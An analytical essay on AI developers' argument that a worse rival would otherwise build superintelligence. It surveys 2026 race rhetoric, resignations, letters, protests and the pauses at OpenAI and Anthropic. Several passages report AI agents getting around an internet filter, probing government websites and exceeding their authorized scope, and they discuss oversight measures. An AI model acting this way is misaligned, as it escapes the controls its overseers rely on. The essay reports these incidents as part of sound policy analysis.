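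Companies have also used the argument to seek looser regulation, even on matters unrelated to catastrophe. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's firm, warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, giving as his main reason that it covered only the largest models, so the warning may not have been decisive. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times and gave the need to beat it as a reason for looser copyright rules on training data. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

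If listeners had accepted the argument as a narrow exception, they would have asked each speaker whether its conditions held. A copyright exemption doesn't meet those conditions, because nobody claims that infringing copyright is a terrible act that a worse infringer would otherwise commit.

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025, calling the race towards a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" and denying, at least for China, that others will build superintelligence anyway. Transformer gives the evidence. China's most comprehensive plan for AI doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and is mostly about using AI in ordinary industries. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will explore paths towards general AI. Beijing has made no concerted effort to gather computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would require. Zhipu, a leading Chinese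 developer, had raised about $2 billion in all, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

This evidence weakens the claim that the two governments are racing each other to superintelligence, but it doesn't show that China would refrain from building it. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. If Scott Alexander is right that China's strategy is to follow the United States, China doesn't need its own plan for superintelligence, though American restraint would then slow China too.

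Transformer's investigation is not independent of the scholarly critique, since it draws on a forthcoming paper whose co-authors include Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's editor. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded several of the groups that shaped Biden's export controls. This shared funding makes its criticism of those groups somewhat more credible.

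One anecdote supports Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning that talk of a race could start one. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House released the Action Plan, announcing a race for global dominance in its first line. A Chinese participant told the meeting that this line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

### The replies to the call for a slowdown

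Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, manages relations with China on AI. On 8 September 2026, four days before Amodei called for a slowdown, he told an audience in Washington that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* also quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

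Trump immediately rejected the slowdown. Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China, and that his allies dismissed the executives' fears as overblown or self-serving. The Associated Press reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) that Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China.

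Amodei says that AI is dangerous and that China would be worse. Trump keeps only the part about China, and since he doesn't admit that AI is harmful, he isn't making a replacement argument. He also suggests that people who warn about AI are doing a rival's work, which is what Sykes and Matza call condemning the condemners. He treats racing as a goal and assumes that only slowing down needs to be defended.

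Trump's officials had already been questioning the motives of people who warn about AI. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would hurt its competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that the accusation was convenient for Anthropic's opponents and that Clark and Amodei were sincerely concerned.

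Bessent is harder to classify. Shortly after Amodei's essay appeared, he told a House committee that it mattered "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", and that the administration wanted the "optimal growth rate" for AI, with safeguards (Yeni Şafak, *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*). In an October interview with Axios, he said that AI companies must take responsibility for their risks and that the United States would propose a system for it and China to warn each other of AI incidents (Stan 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). *وزير الخزانة الأمريكي*, from the Egyptian news site El Balad, reports that his talks with China had also covered AI agents that escape control and non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks. Bessent therefore concedes some danger but, much like the executives, justifies building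 AI by pointing to a worse rival.

The interviewer also asked him about executives who want regulation. According to El Balad, he replied that if they want a slowdown, they should slow down. He may have been challenging their sincerity, since an executive who won't make the sacrifice he recommends looks insincere. But a company that builds only because its rivals do has no reason to stop alone, so we can't infer much about its sincerity from its refusal to go first. The government telling it to go first could also impose a limit on all of the companies. His advice is also hard to reconcile with his remark that America can't pause, because America would have paused if the leading companies had all followed it.

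Earlier in 2026 Bessent had criticized Senator Bernie Sanders for discussing international rules with Chinese scientists. He wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another nation set the global standard. On his view, the duty of care requires staying ahead of other nations.

Chinese responses have varied. Global Times, a state newspaper, saw a wish to hold on to the market behind the American executives' warnings. President Xi was more accommodating at his September summit with Trump, where he said that the two countries could keep discussing AI's risks and prevent its misuse. Victor Gao, the vice-president of a Chinese think tank and not a government spokesman, said that China was so committed to leadership in AI because it would never allow any country to dominate the technology. This is the American argument with the United States as the worse builder. American officials can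 now cite his remarks as proof that China won't stop, and he can cite the Action Plan to make the same claim about the United States.

Some members of Congress have cited the executives' admission of danger while rejecting their justification for building the technology. According to WSVN's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence because "the very people building this technology admit" that it could threaten humanity's future. Representative Ansari made the same argument from Wang's essay. They have few allies so far. Garekar described Congress as divided and inactive, and thought major safety legislation was unlikely before a serious incident.

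### Employees who left and employees who stayed

Sanders was responding to Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic on the day of Bessent's speech. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

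He also described how people at Anthropic see the replacement argument. In a thread that Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes nearly in full, he wrote that they understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He said that executives soften their language for the press and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. His testimony is useful because OpenAI's old emails don't show what people at Anthropic believe in 2026. It suggests that their excuse is sincere, but he is one source and had been at the company for four months.

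Coxon denied both that a company can stay careful while competing and that racing is the best option left, though he didn't claim that others would stop if Anthropic did. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but expected that people under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He thought people had become too afraid of OpenAI and China and were using that fear to justify going faster. In his view, rushing to solve alignment would require extraordinary confidence that no better path existed. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies more feasible, and that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models. He ended by asking researchers at the companies whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

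He gave up his Anthropic shares for his position. The shares vest only after six months, and he resigned about two months short of that, ten weeks before the company went public. This makes it hard to dismiss his warning as a way of raising Anthropic's value, though it doesn't make his forecasts more accurate.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon, his former colleague, that people there believe AI could kill everyone. Hubinger put the chance above 10% within a decade, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another of its safety researchers, wrote that developers carry on because of "a mixture of commercial incentives and a belief" that they are racing less responsible rivals. In the same post, quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he said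 that many staff desperately want to slow down.

Marks mentioned the commercial incentives, which someone merely justifying his employer would have left out. He also seems to have felt that people who stay owe the public an explanation. At Los Alamos, only Rotblat needed one, for leaving, and security officers made him hide the real reason. Coxon gave his reason for leaving publicly in September 2026, and two colleagues who stayed agreed with much of it under their own names. At least among safety researchers at Anthropic, building superintelligence requires a defence.

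In the Associated Press's view, carried by Broadband Breakfast, the companies treated Coxon's post as a chance to advertise their own caution just before they sold shares. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's work on geopolitics, complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already does, such as its use in killing people in war. If she is right, executives may welcome questions about superintelligence because they are more comfortable than others they might face.

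### A letter that accepts half of the argument

Two months before Coxon resigned, employees at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed by the time Axios published *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, and the total later passed 1,300. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*).

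The signers accept that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any company from slowing down alone, but they don't think this settles the matter, because governments could change that pressure. In Holzmann's experiment, being replaceable did not make people more likely to vote for a limit on everyone, so the request is evidence about the signers themselves. The request is modest, however, because signers are asking for the means of slowing down and can later oppose using them.

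Signing also carried little risk for them. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had helped to shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with the White House. Some signers went further in their own statements. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. His colleague Alex Zhao drew a comparison with the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

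Axios calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so promises are worthless without someone to enforce them. In Roussel and colleagues' Trust world, reliable monitoring might be enough. Hassabis said at Davos that he would favour a pause if everyone joined, which fits Trust better. In Trust, anyone who uses the race as an excuse can remove much of the difficulty by letting others check what they do.

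### The coalition and the protests

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety announced a harsher verdict in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Amodei had signed the centre's statement on extinction in 2023. The centre joined at least 80 researchers, executives and academics in signing the "MisAnthropic Statement". According to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), the signatories say that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", and ask readers to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

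The letter's signers deny that Anthropic is the safer builder, the premise its whole defence relies on. They accuse it of weakening its own safety policy and of lobbying for rules that suit it. As Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) observes, the letter makes accusations about the company's conduct and is not a technical test of its models. The letter also doesn't compare Anthropic with anyone else. A company can break its promises and still be more careful than its rivals, so the replacement argument might still hold even if every charge is true.

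Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, one of the signers, said that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public but boast to investors in private that self-improving AI is their competitive advantage. The claim was not very private, since Anthropic made it in a filing with the US securities regulator. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the filing describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Tegmark was still right that the company presents the same process to the public as a danger and to investors as an asset.

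The list of signers makes the statement harder to read as a norm. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and the psychologist Steven Pinker, but also Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of developing AI as fast as possible. Tegmark wants nobody to build superintelligence, while Verdon presumably objects to something else, such as one company's claim to special trust. Stimmer would call this norm neglect, because they agree on the action but not on the reason. The signers can all reject Anthropic's excuse, but they would probably disagree about any actual rule.

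Protesters have been more consistent, and some have faced far more serious consequences. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* reported that nearly 200 people rallied outside Anthropic in March 2026 and demanded that Amodei commit publicly to a pause. Michaël Trazzi, one of the organizers, cited the chief executives' statements that the risk is real. In September dozens marched from OpenAI to Anthropic to City Hall. According to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026), they wanted a pause until stronger safeguards and international rules exist, and called on employees to quit. Police arrested about four people when more than 100 protested the day Anthropic went public. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reported that Coxon was in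 the crowd and that David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, gave a speech.

Guido Reichstadter had earlier spent 30 days on hunger strike outside Anthropic. He told Futurism that none of these companies has "a right to do what they're doing", which he said was consciously endangering his life and everyone else's. He was denying that outcomes alone decide what is right. If he has a right that others not gamble with his life, a company can't justify doing so by saying that another would gamble more recklessly. But this objection would be weaker if Anthropic lowered his risk of dying, because he might then prefer that it continue.

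On 2 December another hunger striker, 22-year-old Elliot Callender, reached his tenth day outside the same building. Pho (2026) reports on him in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* and sees a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. Critics often ask executives why they don't act on what they claim to believe, and Pho's observation suggests the critics could be asked the same question. Many of them would answer that one person's sacrifice changes nothing, which is close to the argument they reject.

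### Critics who answer in writing

Dave Karpf concedes more to Amodei than most critics do. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepts that Amodei has a conscience, believes what he writes and may for the moment pass as the "less-bad-AI-guy". But he argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable, and that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". His main objection is that builders shouldn't judge their own conduct. Amodei compares outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that governments require those supervisors. Without such a requirement, he expects evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

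Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, and doubts that China would push the frontier very far by itself if America paused. If China were the only worry, he writes, there would be ways of managing it. On China, he and Amodei therefore differ only in degree, over how much the rivalry excuses.

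He also reports an exchange that illustrates the demand for reasons. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin had published a list of Anthropic's acts that seemed to contradict its mission, including a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied at length with his own list of choices that had required sacrifices. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, praised him for answering and accepted that several of the sacrifices were large, though he thought circumstances had forced some of the choices. The remark about second place is awkward for Amodei because he wrote in a footnote to his November essay that a race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If the footnote is right, Anthropic has less reason to insist on being ahead.

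Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator, has most plainly stated the view that the argument normalizes building AI. In a debate that Albergotti quotes, he agreed that Anthropic's employees are sincerely worried, but said that this makes things worse, because "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". He gave no example of a developer who had reasoned this way. Musk comes closest. He said a pause was unrealistic when he launched xAI, but he was talking about the whole field, not Anthropic.

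The table sets out what each critic denies and which norm, if any, the critic is pressing on the builders.

| Critic | What the critic denies | Norm pressed | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ó hÉigeartaigh | That China is racing for a decisive advantage | None in particular | None known |
| Coxon | That racers can stay careful, and that no better option exists | Conditional | His job and unvested shares |
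| Signers of the July letter | That nobody can change the race | Duty of care, by joint pacing | Little |
| Signers of the MisAnthropic Statement | That Anthropic is the safer builder | None that all of them share | Little for most |
| Protesters | That a worse rival gives a company the right to endanger people | Conditional, with some calling for prohibition | Arrest for a few, hunger for two |
| Karpf | That the outcome is inevitable, and that builders can judge themselves | Duty of care, enforced by government | None known |
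| Mowshowitz | That China leaves no room for caution | Conditional | None known |

The conditional norm has the widest support among these people. Most would let someone build superintelligence after proving it safe, though several doubt that anyone could prove that soon.

### The case for the defence

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026). Many of the company's critics agree with him on this point. The signers of the July letter say that no company can slow down alone, and Coxon hoped for agreements between companies. Even Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that any real slowdown in Amodei's plan always depends on others, but calls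 his logic coherent.

Kaplan's claim may still be too strong. In the vaccine markets, people who heard that an earlier group had shown restraint became less willing to trade, at least for a while. Anthropic is closely watched, so if it stopped and published its reasons, regulators and rival researchers would notice. Kaplan's remark also seems to conflict with Amodei's later promise to stop if AI can't be built safely. The two are consistent if Kaplan meant a company with imperfect safeguards and Amodei meant a technology that nobody can make safe, but a company under pressure will find it hard to tell which situation it is in.

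The case against stopping alone is stronger for a country. Bessent warned that Chinese developers may offer anyone in the world models with 80% or 90% of the American models' abilities and no safeguards. If the gap is that small, a long American pause would probably give China the lead, and someone who thinks Chinese leadership would be a disaster is right to oppose the pause. Critics who say that China isn't racing have to be confident about what its government would do after an American pause, which they can't learn from its published plans.

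Some defenders object to the remedy as well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares's organization, has proposed an agreement under which the United States and China would gather AI chips in declared facilities, monitor their use and restrict some research. Dossier's opinion piece *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* calls this tyranny. The monitoring is a real drawback, since nobody could enforce a prohibition on superintelligence without watching a great deal of computing. The piece also claims that the people who want to stop the race would cede the future to China, but a treaty that binds China would do that only if China cheated successfully.

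The defenders are therefore largely right that one company, or one country, can't end the race by leaving it. But that is no reason to oppose a limit on all American companies that preserves their lead over China, or a treaty that both governments can verify. The administration has preferred self-regulation to such a limit, and it has so far gone no further toward a treaty than dialogue and a warning system.

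### Who still asks for a reason

Investors asked for very little justification. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion the day after the coalition called it reckless, according to Mint. People who buy shares don't necessarily approve of what a company does, just as the vaccine traders condemned the trades they were making. But in its prospectus, Anthropic presented its approach to self-improving AI as a strength rather than apologizing for it.

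Safety researchers, protesters and a few legislators still expect companies to explain why they are building superintelligence, and many of them find the explanation inadequate. They can embarrass a company, and perhaps deter some recruits, but they can't stop it. The White House could, but it has adopted the argument as policy. Trump and Bessent ask anyone who wants to slow down why this wouldn't help China, rather than asking companies why they are building superintelligence.

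## What the companies have committed to and done

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in 2026 without a government order. Whether this restraint is a costly signal depends on what they gave up and how well that sacrifice fits their stated reasons. Both companies had also written versions of the replacement argument into their safety policies, which define more precisely than most of the speeches when competition from a rival excuses them.

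### Rivals in the companies' own rules

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a non-profit laboratory. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

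This promise limits the excuse by allowing OpenAI to race only against a worse rival. OpenAI would have to give up the lead to a careful, well-meaning one. But it kept the right to decide which rivals qualified, and at the end of 2026 it was still competing with every other leading developer.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets safeguards for dangerous capabilities. The revised version says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to stay more protective than the other developer.

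Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, and a rival releases a model that stops only 50. OpenAI could then relax its safeguards to any level above 50, if it judged that the added risk was small. If another rival released a model that stopped only 20, OpenAI could relax them again. The conditions limit each step, but they don't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards when rivals improve, so the relaxation could become permanent.

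The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy similarly allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without adequate ones, on the ground that doing so would add little to the risk. Under version 3.0, from February 2026, if Anthropic has a significant lead but no "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained", it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has such an argument or no longer has a significant lead.

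This rule does set a condition under which competition stops being an excuse. But the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the rule could seldom require a pause longer than that. It requires no pause from a company that is level with its rivals, which is when the temptation to cut safety is strongest in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Anthropic also estimates its own lead, so a low estimate would free it from the obligation. In practice, then, the excuse remains available for as long as the race is close.

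In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. It said its research institute would explore the matter with others and take unspecified actions to help build the systems needed for a credible pause. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, well-resourced laboratories in different countries would have to act under the same conditions, so the United States and China would both have to join. A day before Anthropic's statement, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules.

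The software newsletter Tech Trenches called Anthropic's offer "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one of the rivals would always refuse, and repeated the charge in *Same Song, New Ticker*. That fairly describes a promise that depends on everyone else. But Parfit's fishermen make the same kind of promise, and it is worthless only if nobody builds a way to enforce it. Anthropic's offer limits the excuse to the extent that Anthropic works to make an agreement possible.

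### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. Axios reported in August that the company had stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. The pause covered work to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI went further in September, when it stopped a training run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. According to Press Trust of India, an agent in that run had got around an internet filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI made resuming conditional on confidence in additional safeguards but set no date.

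Later that month OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised.

In their November essay for OpenAI, Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They complained that they were making such decisions without knowing whether other companies kept comparable standards. OpenAI had therefore paused without assurance that its rivals would do the same. A company that took the replacement argument literally would not have done so. However, a factory that loses control of a dangerous process also shuts it down, whatever its competitors are doing, so the pause can be explained without a new norm.

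### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic had its own incidents over the summer. It halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of each company deciding as it goes.

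Anthropic's longest documented delay was of Mythos, a model that it announced in April as too dangerous for the public. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, Anthropic gave up some of the lead over its rivals that it says it needs to do good. But an unauthorized group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

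The pretraining delay is shorter. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei said the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal the model. He denied that an incident had caused the delay and said Anthropic would extend it if the work was not good enough by January.

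The delay does not affect models that customers already use. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic has also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to work such as alignment. That is about 2% of its roughly 5,300 employees, but the transfer probably matters more than the percentage suggests because they come from the teams that make the models more capable. Anthropic has also held back the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

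The most unusual measure is Anthropic's 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei thinks this is enough to prevent "the tightest version" of recursive self-improvement, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). Reece, a software developer, agrees that the wait would help limit the recursive part.

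Anthropic exempts alignment, security and other safety research from the two-week wait. Older models can presumably continue to help with everything else, so the company would lose only the newest model's advantage over the previous one. The wait could still be useful if people spend it finding faults that would otherwise pass into the next model. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days and to let an agency extend the period.

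### Pachocki's shared limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November that developers agree on limits that none of them would cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. He would base these limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next, so lower values mean better predictions.

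The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures: GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Assuming natural logarithms, this means the models typically gave the right token a probability of 37% and 40%, respectively. When OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, or 47%, it began to get solutions to open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be.

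He did not define the milestone that would let developers pass the first limit. His example was a successor to the current practice of reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. He also did not say who would verify compliance, as International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes, and no other developer had publicly agreed. Because the limit has no number, it doesn't yet require OpenAI to give up anything.

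The measurement also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one splits it into 20% more tokens. If the model with fewer tokens scores 0.84, the other will score 0.70, because it spreads the same total over more tokens. Anthropic would then appear to be at the limit and OpenAI well short of it. Measuring per character would remove this difference, but developers would still need a common set of test data, since OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code.

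Publishing the figures put OpenAI at some disadvantage, because rivals can now see how its models are improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks the company for accepting that disadvantage. Pachocki wrote that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed it. His disclosure is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's sincerity than the proposal it accompanied.

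| Measure | Length | Trigger | What it leaves out | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Attack on Hugging Face | Other training | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's September pause | Until OpenAI trusts its safeguards | Agents exceeding their limits | Less capable models | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | No new date announced | Unreliable behaviour in tests | Existing models | Anyone can see that OpenAI did not release it |
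| Mythos withheld | February to June | Danger of misuse | Training of other models | Anyone can see the release date |
| Pretraining delay | At least six weeks | Higher security and alignment standards | Current models | Anthropic, and any evaluator it allows |
| 14-day wait | Two weeks per frontier model | End of training | Safety and security research | Anthropic, and any evaluator it allows |
| Pachocki's limits | Until developers reach a milestone | An agreed level of perplexity | Not settled | Nobody yet |

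### What went ahead in the same months

Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock listing on 1 June and called for the option of a pause three days later. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between its two pauses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, so at least one major rival kept releasing models while Anthropic waited.

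Anthropic's prospectus, filed publicly on 26 October, lists its commitments to buy computing power. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that they include at least $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI by 2029. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total at roughly $800 billion and quotes The Wall Street Journal's finding that most of the company's cloud contracts are noncancelable.

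These contracts would make it harder for Anthropic to keep Amodei's promise to stop if AI can't be built safely. Anthropic expects to owe SpaceXAI alone about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. If its models stopped improving and others overtook them, it could still use the chips to serve existing customers, but it probably wouldn't earn enough to cover everything it has promised to pay. Anthropic justifies its work by the need for a more careful builder, but it has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, which is Elon Musk's AI company and a direct competitor.

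Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. In his reading, the company does not plan to limit the pace of frontier development by itself. It will admit evaluators, but the other measures must apply across the industry. Five weeks later Amodei announced a delay and a wait that did not depend on rivals, so Anthropic has done somewhat more on its own than Mowshowitz expected from the prospectus.

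Six weeks is a substantial part of a lead of a few months, but the lost revenue may be small. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $7.8 billion per six weeks. If the next model would increase revenue by a tenth, selling it six weeks later would cost about $0.8 billion, roughly 1% of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised from its listing. This assumes that the delay doesn't lose customers for good, which it might if a competitor released a better model in the meantime.

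Six weeks is also a short delay given how much faster AI is improving. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Even if the delay stopped all of Anthropic's progress for six weeks, and it stops much less than that, the company would still make 77% more progress over the year at the doubled rate than in a full year at the old rate.

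Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches cautions that nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay, because MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global stock indexes at the day's close, which forced index funds to buy the shares.

### Checking the delay from outside

Tech Trenches mainly complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspects that the company may simply have finished training one generation of models and needed its computers for the later stages of their development, which would make the "delay" a normal gap between two training runs. Another commenter thinks an employee would expose the pause if it were mostly fake.

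The best outside evidence that Anthropic delayed something is its prospectus, in which it told investors in October, before the listing, that it had put off pretraining for more than a month. Because companies can face legal action for false statements to investors, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic delayed something. But the purpose given in the prospectus was protection against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Amodei added alignment as a purpose a month later. Anthropic may have extended the plan, or it may have chosen the reason that suited each audience.

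An evaluator with full access could settle much of this. Planning documents from before the decision would show whether pretraining was due in November, and computer logs would show whether it began early. The 14-day wait would be harder to check because, although logs could show who used the new model, someone would have to decide whether the work counted as safety research. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful.

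Amodei's answer is to let such evaluators in. In September he admitted that even in reports hundreds of pages long, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, welcomes this as a concession that a long report need not be complete. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators employee-like access in September, and by November Amodei had reported that embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic.

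METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from August to October and found that the company's own use of AI probably accounted for around 80% of the speed-up in its progress, which does little to make Anthropic look cautious. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz praises both companies' commitment but thinks neither has given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. Embedded evaluators can make Anthropic's claims more credible without letting the public verify them.

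Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Pacing would let the government block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

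Anthropic had been less ambitious in private. In October, Politico reported that the company was promoting a draft bill in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. In the June framework that accompanied Amodei's policy essay, Anthropic had opposed overriding state law without an equally strong federal law, but the draft would have overridden some state safety rules. Two days after the report, an Anthropic official said the company would revise that part of the draft.

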